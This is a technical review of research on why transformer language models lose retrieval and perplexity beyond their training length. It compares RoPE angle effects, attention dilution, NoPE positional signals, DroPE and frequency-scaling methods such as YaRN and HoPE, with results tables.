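In these models, unseen angles cause retrieval to fail by 16K tokens, and most of the harm from dilution comes later, between 16K and 32K. Dilution is hard to detect in an unmodified RoPE model because retrieval has already failed before dilution would matter. It becomes visible once a fix brings the angles back into the range seen in training, which may be one reason YaRN includes a sharpening factor.

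The order could differ in larger models. A head with wider gaps between its scores can tolerate more tokens, and the experiments that isolate dilution used only models with 345 million parameters. The evidence on angles includes a larger model. When Hu, Wei and colleagues converted a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to HiLS, the RoPE version's score on RULER fell from 99 percent at 8K to 51 percent at 16K and 4 percent at 64K, while the HoPE version still scored 97 percent at 64K. They did not test log scaling with full attention at that size.

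The training data may also have made retrieval look easier than it is. Hu and colleagues turned 5 percent of the training samples into RULER-style retrieval tasks, because models this small follow instructions poorly. The models had practised finding planted facts, and may have learned unusually sharp attention as a result. Without this practice, dilution might set in sooner. The scoring was also lenient, because the model received the correct earlier tokens of each answer while predicting the next one.

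Part of the decline remains even with log scaling. With scaling, the HoPE model at 128K finds 98 percent of single needles but only 48 percent of the facts in the multi-key task. Fitting a multiplier to each head might recover more. Stopping the slow rotations also does not remove the position signals that the model learns from the causal mask, and these might cause some of the remaining loss.

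## Why do models without rotary embeddings also fail on long inputs?

Models without RoPE also fail on long inputs because they learn to infer position from the causal mask, and what they learn fits only the positions used in training. Their perplexity can rise more than twentyfold at twice the training length, and they lose attention to the first token just as RoPE models do. Since these models have no rotation angles, unseen angles cannot be the only cause of failure. However, removing RoPE near the end of training gives better results than never using it.

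### How the causal mask reveals position

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The model without position embeddings (NoPE) had a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for learned position vectors and 12.51 for ALiBi. The NoPE model still used word order, since shuffling the text before a token raised the loss on that token from about 4 to about 11.

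They then trained probes, small networks that try to predict a token's position from its hidden state, while keeping the language model fixed. The probes did no better than chance in the first layer but could detect position within four layers. By the middle of the NoPE model, they were about as accurate as in the model with learned position vectors.

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask lets a model infer how many tokens come before each one. A model in which every token can attend in both directions can't infer position this way. When they trained such a model to fill in missing words, its perplexity was 147 without position embeddings and about 4 with them.

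A single attention head can count positions. If it gives equal weight to all t tokens it can attend to, and the start marker has a value of one while every other token has a value of zero, its output is 1/t, which a feed-forward network can convert into a position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) that the first layer of a NoPE model can recover absolute positions, and that later layers can use them to add to each attention score a term that depends only on distance. For example, if a query at position n contains the coordinates (1, −n) and a key at position m contains (m, 1), the dot product of these coordinates is m − n, a distance penalty like ALiBi's.

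Some of the position signal exists before training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that probes could read position from a causal transformer with random, frozen weights and random input vectors, and that the probes were more accurate with more layers. The signal probably comes from the averaging described earlier, which makes the attention outputs of later tokens vary less.

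The counting head also shows why this knowledge can be tied to the training length. Its output falls by only 0.000018 between positions 7,000 and 8,000, so a feed-forward network must amplify tiny differences to distinguish the two. Between 8,000 and 16,000, the head's output falls by another 0.000063. If training stopped at 8,000, the network was never trained on that range, and the amplification can push the network's output far from the values it produced in training.

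NoPE at first seemed to be a solution because of its results on small tasks, but language modelling over thousands of tokens proved much harder. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained 107-million-parameter models on ten small tasks, including addition, sorting and copying. In most tasks, the models trained on problems of length up to 20 and were tested on lengths up to 40. NoPE ranked best on average, while RoPE generalised poorly.

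### The same collapse, slightly later

In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a NoPE version of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Its perplexity stayed close to normal on inputs up to about 20 percent longer than that, compared with 10 percent for the RoPE version. The table gives perplexities on the PG-19 books, including those of NoPE models whose attention scores the researchers multiplied by a constant.

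| Model | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 14.5 | 491.4 | 488.5 | 599.5 |
| NoPE | 14.6 | 326.9 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, scores × 1.2 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 513.7 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, scores × 1.5 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 45.3 | 224.1 |
| NoPE, one factor per head | 18.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 30.4 |

In both unmodified models, attention began to spread over more tokens at the point where perplexity began to rise. A factor of 1.2 was enough to repair the NoPE model at 4K. In the RoPE model, no factor between 0.8 and 1.4 changed where attention began to spread, which suggests that RoPE adds a problem that sharpening cannot solve. The method in the last row required a little training on long texts to find a separate factor for each of the model's 704 heads.

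Wang and colleagues attribute the NoPE failure to attention spreading, but the number of tokens alone can hardly explain such an abrupt change. If the scores stay the same, 20 percent more tokens can reduce any one attention weight by at most a sixth. Either small losses build up from layer to layer, or the scores change. Without rotation, a token's position can affect its scores only through its hidden state and the hidden states of the tokens it attends to.

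### Position becomes easier to read as retrieval fails

Hu and colleagues examined those hidden states in a NoPE version of HiLS, whose sparse attention limits dilution. They trained the model on 8K-token sequences and fitted a probe to each layer to predict each token's position from its hidden state. Always guessing the same position would be wrong by 2,016 tokens on average.

After 10,000 training steps, the probes' average error was 40.3 percent below that figure. After 30,000 steps it was 47.5 percent below, or about 1,060 tokens. Over the same period, the model's mean score on three RULER tasks rose from 82.3 to 88.7 percent at 8K and fell from 42.0 to 1.0 percent at 128K. Further training improved the model within its training length but made it much worse far beyond that length, which Hu and colleagues call positional overfitting.

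In the HoPE version, which keeps only the fast rotations, the probes hardly improved during training (from 14.3 to 14.9 percent), and retrieval remained strong up to 512K. The fast rotations encode the order of nearby tokens, so the model may be less likely to learn to derive position from the mask.

Hu and colleagues also applied probes fitted on the first 8K tokens to 32K inputs, without refitting them. In the middle layers of the NoPE model, the probes stayed fairly accurate up to about 16K and then got worse. Retrieval declined similarly, with the model finding 92 percent of single facts at 16K and 44 percent at 32K.

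A third version adds a learned amount to each score according to distance, as Google's T5 model does. Its probes reduced the error by 36.7 percent and lost accuracy over much the same range as the NoPE model's, yet the model still found 96 percent of single facts at 512K. A model can therefore still retrieve single facts when its readable position signal does not extend beyond the training length. The evidence linking the signal to the failure comes from three versions of one small model, and the probes measured the signal without changing it.

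### Positional vectors and the first tokens

In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged the hidden states at each position over 32,000 texts. The content differs from text to text and largely averages out, which leaves what they call the positional vector of that position. For most of their models, they took the finished TinyLlama, which uses RoPE, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens in several variants, some without position embeddings. The training sequences were always 2,048 tokens long.

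After the first layer of these models, only about the first four tokens had distinctive positional vectors. By the seventh layer, every position had one. To trace where the later vectors came from, Dong and colleagues removed parts of the value vectors of early tokens. In the NoPE variant, removing the positional part from the first four tokens raised perplexity from 7.56 to more than 1,000. Removing it from roughly the next 250 tokens raised perplexity only to 13.36, and removing the content part from the first four raised it to 8.20. Dong and colleagues describe the first tokens as anchors for the positions of all later ones.

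The counting head suggests how an anchor can work. The first token passes the same value to every later token, but its weight in such a head shrinks as more tokens share the attention. The size of its contribution to a later token therefore indicates how far into the input that token is.

The most informative experiment limited how far each token could attend in models with no positional encoding (NoPE). In one variant, each token attended only to the latest 512 tokens. This model has no rotation angles, its queries attend to no more tokens on long inputs than in training, and most tokens could not attend to the first token even in training. Its perplexity on PG-19 still rose from 12.86 at 2K tokens to 713.51 at 4K. A variant with an 80-token window remained stable up to 8K.

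The difference makes sense if position information has to travel from the start of the input. It can move forward by at most one window per layer. TinyLlama has 22 layers, so the information can reach position 11,264 with the larger window but only 1,760 with the smaller one. Beyond that limit, all tokens share the same positional vector. In the model with the smaller window, the limit is within the training length, so longer inputs produce no new vectors.

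Dong and colleagues also repaired a NoPE model by replacing its positional vectors. In the fourth layer, they subtracted the positional vector at each position after the first four and added a stretched version, so that 4K tokens covered roughly the range that 2K had covered before. Perplexity at 4K fell from more than 1,000 to 15.58. In a second NoPE model, trained from scratch, it fell from 110.7 to 29.5, close to that model's 29.0 at 2K. Unseen positional vectors are therefore a cause of failure in these models. The repair worked less well at 8K, where the first model's perplexity was still 73.79.

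### Why sharper attention repairs a NoPE model

Multiplying the scores appears to work partly because it also stretches the positional vectors. Dong and colleagues found that a factor of 1.2 stretched the vectors of the trained range over 2.56 times as many tokens, and a factor of 1.3 stretched them over 4.30 times as many.

A small change to the counting head gives almost the same numbers. Suppose the start marker scores g points higher than all other tokens. Multiplying every score by λ raises its weight, so a token at position n receives the weight that a token at about

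n / e^((λ − 1)g)

received before. If g is 4.8, the stretch is 2.6 for a factor of 1.2 and 4.2 for a factor of 1.3. A real model has many heads and no single g, so the close match may be partly luck.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea by multiplying only the scores of the first tokens. The vectors stretched by 2.38 and 4.10, and perplexity at 4K was 9.82, compared with 8.95 when they multiplied all the scores. If the factor of 1.2 helped only by concentrating attention on relevant tokens, strengthening the first tokens alone should not have worked nearly as well. So the success of sharpening in a NoPE model is weak evidence that dilution caused the failure.

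### Losing the first token without any rotation

The NoPE model trained from scratch also lost its attention sink. The average attention weight on the first tokens was 0.17 for tokens within the training length, 0.02 for tokens up to 50 percent beyond it, and 0.0006 for tokens 50 to 100 percent beyond it. For Llama 3 8B, the weights were 0.467, 0.1 and 0.005.

Some models can therefore lose the sink without rotation. The account by Wertheimer and colleagues may still hold for Llama 3, where attention computed from unrotated queries and keys kept the sink, because models with and without rotary embeddings can lose it for different reasons. In a NoPE model, the unseen positional vectors become part of the queries and keys and can change the attention scores directly.

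### The hidden signal in RoPE models

RoPE models also have a causal mask, so they can learn absolute position in the same way. Dong and colleagues attribute failure on long inputs mainly to unseen positional vectors, whether or not the model uses RoPE. Their evidence for RoPE models is weaker. In the RoPE variant of TinyLlama, removing the positional part of the first four tokens' values only doubled perplexity, from 6.06 to 12.28. In Llama 3 8B, it raised perplexity from 6.74 to 17.2, and removing the content part of those values had about as much effect.

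The positional vectors of RoPE models change abruptly beyond the training length. This change could just as easily be a result of the failure as its cause, because a positional vector is an average of hidden states, and unseen angles disturb those states. The experiment that replaced positional vectors to distinguish cause from result used only NoPE models.

With a window of 512 tokens, a RoPE variant remained stable up to 8K tokens, with steady positional vectors, but the NoPE variant collapsed. Both had 22 layers through which position information could spread. A model with RoPE seems to rely less on the signal from the mask.

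*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* measured how much of the variation in each head's attention scores absolute position explains beyond what distance explains, in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B. The average was 1.4 to 1.8 percent. Removing the causal mask eliminated 65 to 91 percent of this effect. The paper attributes the rest to hidden states that vary with position. In Llama, replacing the start marker's embedding with a random token's reduced the remaining effect by 40 percent for the first five queries.

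The effect was strongest at the beginning of the input. Absolute position explained an additional 25 to 31 percent of the variation for the first five queries, but only about 3 percent by positions 12 to 24, and less after that. The main measurements, which used inputs of 256 tokens, show that RoPE models carry information about absolute position. But this signal is already weak after 25 tokens, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of a collapse after 8,000 tokens.

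### Training with RoPE and then removing it

Gelberg and colleagues propose DroPE, a method that uses RoPE only while it is useful for training. They train a model with RoPE, remove the rotation from every layer, and then briefly continue training at the original length so that the model can adapt. This last step, which they call recalibration, requires no long texts.

The first DroPE test used models with about half a billion parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens in sequences of 1,024. The DroPE model used RoPE for the first 14 billion tokens and no position embedding for the last 2 billion. Its final perplexity was 21.73, practically the same as the 21.72 of a model that kept RoPE throughout. A model that never had RoPE reached 23.77, and one that dropped it halfway through training reached 22.42.

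They then tested retrieval at twice the training length, with four planted facts per input. The model had to give the values for several keys, the value for one key among several, or all the values of one key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. NTK scaling, like YaRN, slows the slowly rotating pairs the most.

| Model | Several keys | One key among several | All values of one key |
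|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

The two models tested without position embeddings, NoPE and DroPE, retrieved some facts in every task, while the unmodified RoPE model retrieved none. Rotation therefore contributes greatly to the RoPE model's total failure at this length. But even DroPE missed more than half of the facts in every task.

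DroPE also works on existing models. Gelberg and colleagues applied it to SmolLM, an open model with 360 million parameters and a training length of 2,048 tokens. The model regained 95 percent of its ability on short inputs after less than 5 billion tokens of recalibration, under 1 percent of its original training. When the task was to find a single planted fact, the DroPE version was correct 75 percent of the time at twice the training length, 55 percent at four times and 52 percent at eight times. The original model with YaRN scored 48, 26 and 12 percent at the same lengths. Gelberg and colleagues argue that frequency scaling distorts the slow rotations that heads use to match distant content.

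The advantage was smaller on realistic tasks. Across all of LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, DroPE raised SmolLM's average to 13.8, compared with 13.1 for YaRN. With DroPE and 20 billion tokens of recalibration, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 on three long-document tasks, compared with 21.9 for the better of two scaling methods and 20.0 for the unmodified model.

### Why RoPE helps training

Gelberg and colleagues argue that RoPE helps because it biases attention heads toward certain positions from the first training step, whereas a NoPE model has to develop this bias slowly. The difference is clearest when an input repeats a single token. In a NoPE model, all the keys are then identical, so every head spreads its attention evenly, whatever its query and key matrices are. The gradients for those matrices are therefore zero, and the model learns nothing about attention from this input. With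 RoPE, the scores still vary with distance, so the heads can learn from it.

Real inputs are not constant, but at the start of training the vectors of different tokens are all small and random, so they differ little. To measure a head's preference for certain positions, Gelberg and colleagues use

A = (1/T) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ,

where T is the number of tokens, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, and the constants cᵢⱼ describe the pattern of interest and sum to zero for each i. For a head that attends to the current token, for example, cᵢⱼ is positive when j equals i and negative otherwise.

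They proved that in a NoPE model, if token vectors at the first layer differ from the average of the vectors up to any later point by at most a small amount ε, then A and its gradients are at most a constant times ε in every layer. The constants do not depend on input length. This is because near-identical vectors produce near-uniform attention, and averaging them almost uniformly makes them no more distinct for the next layer.

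The theorem applies only to the start of training, and its constants can grow quickly with the number of layers. But measurements on untrained models agreed with it. For heads that attend to the current or previous token, the gradients were larger with RoPE in every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

### Why does DroPE extend further than NoPE?

DroPE may lead partly because it is a better model. Its perplexity was two points lower than NoPE's within the training length. Its largest lead in retrieval was on the task with several keys, where Gelberg and colleagues expect strong models to do best. It led by only five and two points on the other two tasks.

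The comparison may also favour DroPE because Gelberg and colleagues multiplied its attention scores on long inputs by a factor tuned for low perplexity, but mention no such factor for the NoPE baseline. For the DroPE model trained from scratch, the factor was 1.29 at twice the training length. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a factor of 1.2 reduced a NoPE model's perplexity at twice the training length from 327 to 16.

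Removing RoPE does not seem to be enough without this adjustment. Dong and colleagues made their main NoPE model much as a DroPE model is made, by removing RoPE from a trained model and continuing training at the original length. Its perplexity at 4K exceeded 1,000, but the adjustment, with a factor of 1.2, lowered it to 17.05.

DroPE may also give the model less time to overfit to positions. Hu and colleagues' NoPE model still scored 42 percent at 128K after a third of its training but later lost this ability. The DroPE model trained from scratch spent only 2 billion tokens without RoPE. However, SmolLM's recalibration ran for at least 30 billion tokens, about as many as Hu and colleagues' model was trained on in total, and SmolLM still retrieved half of the facts at eight times its training length. If time without RoPE were all that mattered, SmolLM should have overfitted too. Perhaps the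 attention patterns a model learns with RoPE make it less dependent on a position signal from the mask.

Recalibration changes how a model attends. In an informal comparison on ten short texts, the DroPE version of Llama 2 7B had 39 percent fewer unusually large values in its queries than the original, and 11 percent fewer in its keys. Setting the large values to zero raised perplexity from 1.3 to 1,508 in the original but only from 1.5 to 23 in the DroPE version. The original depends much more than the DroPE version on a few large coordinates, mostly in the slow rotation pairs. The comparison did not test whether this difference helps on long inputs.

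Tuning a sharpening factor for the NoPE baseline as well would show how much of DroPE's lead comes from sharpening. Fitting position probes to a DroPE model throughout a long recalibration would show whether the model starts to overfit. Testing retrieval at many times the training length over the same period would show whether it declines as the model overfits.

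## What do changes to the rotation frequencies reveal about the cause?

Changing the rotation frequencies can restore most of a failing model's retrieval without retraining, so unseen angles must be a main cause of the collapse. In one 3-billion-parameter model, further slowing the slow rotation pairs raised the RULER score at twice the training length from 0.1 to 45 percent. But models that have seen every angle in training still lose accuracy on longer inputs, partly because of attention dilution. Researchers disagree about how much distant text a model can use after its frequencies are changed.

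### Three ways to slow the rotation

Suppose an input is s times as long as the training length L. Position interpolation, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, slows every pair by the same factor:

θᵢ′ = θᵢ / s.

With s = 2, a distance of 8,000 tokens produces the angles that 4,000 tokens produced in training, so no angle is too large. But short distances change too. A head that attended to the previous token now gives its highest score to the token two places back, because that token now has the angle that the previous token had in training. The bound that Chen and colleagues proved guarantees that the scores stay moderate, but not that the right token gets the highest score.

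NTK-aware scaling, which a Reddit user called bloc97 posted in June 2023, slows the fast pairs less:

θᵢ′ = θᵢ · s^(−2i/(d−2)).

NTK-aware scaling multiplies the base by s^(d/(d−2)), which leaves the first pair's frequency unchanged and slows the last pair by the full factor s. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. Li and colleagues explain in *CoPE* that, under this theory, networks have difficulty learning high-frequency features, which is a reason to leave the fast pairs mostly alone.

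YaRN, which Bowen Peng and colleagues published later in 2023, treats each pair according to the number of turns it makes in training, r = Lθᵢ/2π:

θᵢ′ = θᵢ · (w + (1 − w)/s), where w = (r − 1)/31, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

YaRN keeps the frequency of pairs that make more than 32 turns and slows pairs that make less than one turn by the full factor s. In Llama 2, this leaves 21 pairs unchanged, slows 18 by the full factor and slows the other 25 by intermediate amounts. YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by (1 + 0.1 ln s)² to counter dilution.

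The table shows the angles that a fast pair and a slow pair of Llama 2 add between a query and a key when s is 2.

| Pair | Distance in tokens | Unmodified | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (fast) | 1 | 18.1° | 9.1° | 16.6° | 18.1° |
| 50 (slow) | 4,096 | 176° | 88° | 102° | 88° |
| 50 (slow) | 8,192 | 352° | 176° | 203° | 176° |

Pair 50, a slow pair, never turned more than 176 degrees in training. At 8,192 tokens, position interpolation and YaRN keep it within that range, while NTK-aware scaling lets it turn 27 degrees further. All three methods also change its angle at 4,096 tokens, a distance that occurred in training. YaRN doesn't change the fast pairs, so its side effects are mainly on heads that match content.

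Without retraining, position interpolation does much worse than NTK-aware scaling. When Gelberg and colleagues hid a single fact in inputs twice as long as SmolLM's training length, the model found it 0 percent of the time with position interpolation, 30 percent with NTK-aware scaling and 48 percent with YaRN. If unseen angles were the only problem, position interpolation should have done at least as well as NTK-aware scaling. An angle therefore has to be both familiar and close to the one that the head learned to use at that distance.

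Measurements of attention weights fit this explanation. *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares how versions of Llama 2 7B distribute attention over positions, averaged over many inputs. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. At 2K tokens, the divergence from the original model was 0.05 with YaRN, 0.06 with NTK-aware scaling and 1.29 with position interpolation, so position interpolation disturbs attention even on short inputs. The divergence cannot normally exceed 1, so these values are probably scaled, and only their relative sizes are informative.

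At 8K tokens, Zhong and colleagues used Llama 3 as the reference because its training covered that length. Unmodified Llama 2's attention differed from Llama 3's by 2.57, versus 2.29 with position interpolation, 1.72 with YaRN and 1.68 with NTK-aware scaling. They conclude that these methods work by keeping attention patterns close to those of training. This is weaker evidence than the comparison at 2K, because Llama 3 differs from Llama 2 in much more than training length. An average over many heads can also look normal while the few heads that retrieve facts attend to the wrong tokens.

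### Changing one thing at a time

Wertheimer and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Their method, RoPE-ID (for "in distribution"), combines two changes, which they also tested separately.

The standard models rotated all coordinates with a base of 500,000, so half of the coordinate pairs did not complete a full turn in training. The "fast only" models also rotated all coordinates, but used a base of 652 so that even the slowest pair completed a turn. The "half rotated" models kept the usual range of frequencies but rotated only half the coordinates of each head. RoPE-ID also rotated half the coordinates, with periods between 32 and 2,048 tokens, so each pair made at least two turns in training. For YaRN, Wertheimer and colleagues changed the standard models' frequencies at test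 time.

They tested RoPE-ID with and without a multiplier on the attention scores. In their code, the multiplier for a position n is

(1 + 0.1 ln(max(n, 4,096) / 4,096))²,

which is 1 up to the training length, 1.14 at 8K and 1.30 at 16K. The formula printed in the paper differs from the code and would give the same factor, about 3.4, at every length from 4,096 tokens up. The average RULER scores, in percent, were as follows.

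| Method | 1B, 4K | 1B, 8K | 1B, 16K | 3B, 4K | 3B, 8K | 3B, 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RoPE | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Fast only | 16.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Half rotated | 43.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| YaRN | 40.2 | 35.6 | 30.3 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |
| RoPE-ID, no multiplier | 39.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 | 44.9 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| RoPE-ID with multiplier | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

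YaRN uses the same trained weights as standard RoPE, so the standard model must already have been able to retrieve facts from inputs of 8K and 16K tokens. A failure to learn to use that much text therefore can't be the cause. The result doesn't show whether the cause is the rotation angles or diluted attention, because YaRN changes the angles and also sharpens attention.

A model can fail at longer lengths even if some of its coordinates are independent of position. In the half-rotated models, half of each query and key never rotated, so matches in those coordinates had the same attention score at any distance. These models performed best at 4K but failed as completely as standard RoPE at 8K. Evidently, the rotating half could distort the attention scores enough to ruin retrieval.

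At 8K, the fast-only models had no rotation angles substantially different from those in training, and their scores roughly halved instead of falling to zero, which supports unseen angles as the cause of the total collapse. But these models were already poor at retrieval within the training length, even though the 3B version nearly matched the standard model on three common-sense tests with short inputs (51.6 percent versus 52.0). Without slow or unrotated coordinates, a head has no reliable way to match content at an unknown distance, because a query and key that line up at one distance point in opposite directions at a slightly greater one.

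RoPE-ID without the multiplier has familiar angles and stable coordinates for matching content, yet the 3B model's score still fell by half between 4K and 16K. The multiplier prevented nearly all of that decline without changing the weights or rotations, so the remaining problem was mainly dilution. The multiplier's effect was strongest on a harder version of the single-fact task, where it raised accuracy at 16K from 13 to 86 percent.

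The averages combine very different tasks. At 4K, the standard 3B model found single facts 93 to 100 percent of the time but scored below 8 percent on the two hardest tasks with many similar facts. Tasks that a model cannot do at 4K provide no information about what happens on longer inputs.

### Is one full turn enough?

Wertheimer and colleagues also trained variants of the 1B model that show how fast the slowest pair has to rotate. With the usual longest period of 2,048 tokens, RoPE-ID scored 39, 36 and 31 percent at 4K, 8K and 16K. With a longest period of 4,096 tokens, it scored 36, 21 and 16 percent. In both versions, every pair completed a full turn in training.

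A pair of dimensions can therefore cause problems even though training covered all its angles. Wertheimer and colleagues suggest that the clusters of queries and keys have not finished drifting after one turn. Another possible reason is that some angles are rare in training. If the period equals the training length, angles in the last quarter of the turn occur only between tokens more than 3,072 places apart, about 6 percent of the token pairs in a training sequence. With a period of 2,048, these angles also occur at shorter distances, and their share rises to about 16 percent.

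Rotating fewer coordinates helped up to a point. At 16K, the 1B model scored 9 percent with seven eighths of the coordinates rotated, 31 percent with half, and 36 percent with a quarter. With only an eighth rotated, it scored 2 percent at 16K, although its 46 percent at 4K was the best result of all. Wertheimer and colleagues think that a model with too little explicit position information learns to infer position in another way that does not carry over to longer inputs. This resembles the overfitting to position that Hu and colleagues observed in models without any rotation.

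RoPE-ID's success is weaker evidence that losing the attention sink causes the failure. The method keeps the clusters of queries and keys apart on long inputs, as the sink explanation requires, but it also removes the unseen angles, and those angles could harm heads directly. Wertheimer and colleagues also did not report the first token's attention weight in the models they trained.

### Stopping the slow rotations

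HoPE, which stops rotating every pair that would not complete a full turn in training, makes a similar change for a different reason. The half-rotated models also leave many coordinates unrotated, but they keep some slow rotations. They score almost zero at twice their training length, while the HoPE model that Hu and colleagues trained found 99 percent of single facts at twice its own. So whether any pairs rotate slowly seems to matter more than how many pairs rotate.

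Removing most of the slow rotations does not necessarily prevent failure beyond the training length. Karypis and colleagues trained models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs did not rotate. With 32 pairs, a base of 10,000 and a training length of 2,048, three of the pairs that still rotated did not complete a full turn within that length. These models also deteriorated beyond the training length, though less sharply than models with learned frequencies.

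Hu and colleagues compare slowing the rotations with stopping them more cleanly in HiLS, their model that attends only to selected blocks of text. With ordinary RoPE, HiLS found no facts at 16K tokens. With YaRN, it found single facts 100 percent of the time, again without retraining. This is stronger evidence that unseen angles cause the failure than YaRN's success with full attention, because YaRN also sharpens attention, which should matter less in a model that reads so few tokens.

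YaRN helped less as the context grew, however. At 128K, HiLS with YaRN retrieved 71 percent of facts in the single-fact task and 27 percent in the multi-key task, while the version trained with HoPE retrieved 100 and 88 percent. At that length, YaRN slowed the slowest-rotating pairs by a factor of 16. A model trained without slow rotations needs no such adjustment, so its heads match distant content in the same way at every length.

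*CoPE* argues that stopping the slow pairs abruptly is harmful in itself. Removing all the waves below some frequency leaves a sharp edge in the sum of cosines that makes up a score. In signal processing, such an edge causes ripples that fade slowly with distance, in proportion to 1/distance. Li and colleagues fear that these ripples create false matches with distant tokens. They instead reduce the slow pairs gradually, with a weight that falls from one to zero:

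w = ½ [1 + cos(π (θ_start − θ) / (θ_start − θ_min))],

where θ_start is the frequency at which the reduction begins and θ_min is the lowest frequency in the model.

They trained models on sequences of 64K tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 256K, using YaRN beyond the training length. The scores on two groups of long-document tasks were as follows.

| Task | Method | 8K | 64K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
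| Summaries | RoPE | 29.2 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| Summaries | Abrupt stop | 25.7 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Summaries | Gradual reduction | 29.8 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Question answering | RoPE | 6.5 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Question answering | Abrupt stop | 7.4 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| Question answering | Gradual reduction | 13.1 | 15.1 | 19.1 |

These results provide little evidence about unseen angles. The gradual method doubled the question-answering score at 8K, well within the training length, and the RoPE model's largest drop in summarisation came before 64K. Unseen angles would begin beyond 64K, but YaRN had already corrected the frequencies there. The gains suggest that slow rotations can also hurt performance at distances that occur in training.

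The ripple explanation is also incomplete. The theorem concerns waves that become weaker, but the method changes the rotation frequencies, which slows the waves without reducing their amplitude. The abrupt version's poor results also contrast with those of Hu and colleagues, who had great success with an abrupt stop. Their models never had slow rotations to rely on. A model that learns to use slow rotations and then loses them in a later training stage may need more time to adapt, but neither paper tested this.

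### Letting training choose the frequencies

LeRoPE, by Karypis and colleagues, multiplies each frequency by e^α, with one learned α per pair. All layers and heads share the same 32 values of α. The frequencies start at their ordinary values, so the result shows how training changes them when it minimizes only the loss within the training length.

Training left the fast pairs almost unchanged and slowed the slowest ones until they hardly rotated. This happened at every model size tested and with different random seeds. Slow rotation therefore seems to be of little use as a signal of position, which supports the designs that remove it. The benefit of training the frequencies was small, as an ordinary RoPE model with 2.5 billion parameters would have needed 3.4 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

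The exception was the dominant pair, whose period became about 2.2 times the training length. In the 2.5-billion-parameter model, this was pair 17. At its ordinary frequency, it would have turned once every 838 tokens, or more than twice in each training sequence. Training stretched the period to 4,170 tokens, so the pair made only about half a turn. This improved the model at the lengths it was trained on, but it moved a pair that was safe on long inputs into the range where new angles do the most harm.

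The model came to depend heavily on this pair. Setting its contribution to zero raised the loss by 0.76, compared with only 0.07 for the next most important pair. Karypis and colleagues then slowed only this pair's rotation at twice the training length, which prevented the sudden rise in perplexity. Perplexity on tokens past the training length was 8.97 with the other 31 pairs unchanged, compared with 8.78 when they applied YaRN to all pairs.

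This is some of the most direct evidence that unseen angles can break a model, because the repair changed the rotation of only one pair. It does not show that one pair is responsible in ordinary models, since RoPE models of the same size spread the effect of position over several pairs. In this experiment, Karypis and colleagues also measured only perplexity, not retrieval.

Raising the base has a similar effect to learning the frequencies. In models with 217 million parameters, raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 gave about 60 percent of LeRoPE's gain, while lowering it to 2,048 made predictions worse. So within the training length, models do better when the slow pairs rotate even more slowly. On longer inputs, slow pairs are harmless only if they barely rotate.

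### Does YaRN retrieve distant text?

Gelberg and colleagues concluded that YaRN without further training behaves like cropping the input to the training length. If a fact is equally likely to be anywhere in the input, a cropped model can find it in half of tests at twice the training length, in a quarter at four times the training length, and so on. In their later tests, SmolLM with YaRN came within two points of these figures. Other groups reported much higher percentages. The table gives the percentage of single planted facts that each model found with YaRN. The figures from Wertheimer and colleagues are averages over three tasks.

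| Source | Parameters | Training length | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from cropping | – | – | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Gelberg and colleagues | 360 million | 2K | 48 | 26 | 12 |
| Hu and colleagues | 345 million | 8K | 99 | 92 | 74 |
| Wertheimer and colleagues | 1 billion | 4K | 94 | 85 | not tested |
| Wertheimer and colleagues | 3 billion | 4K | 99.5 | 97 | not tested |

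Model size cannot explain the difference, because the models in the first two experiments are almost the same size. The number of slow pairs that YaRN has to compress cannot explain it either. The formula for incomplete turns shows that about a third of SmolLM's pairs (11 of 32) do not complete a turn in training. In the models of Wertheimer and colleagues, half of the pairs do not, yet YaRN worked much better.

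The training on planted facts and the lenient scoring probably explain part of the high result from Hu and colleagues. Wertheimer and colleagues also found strong retrieval but mention no such training, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

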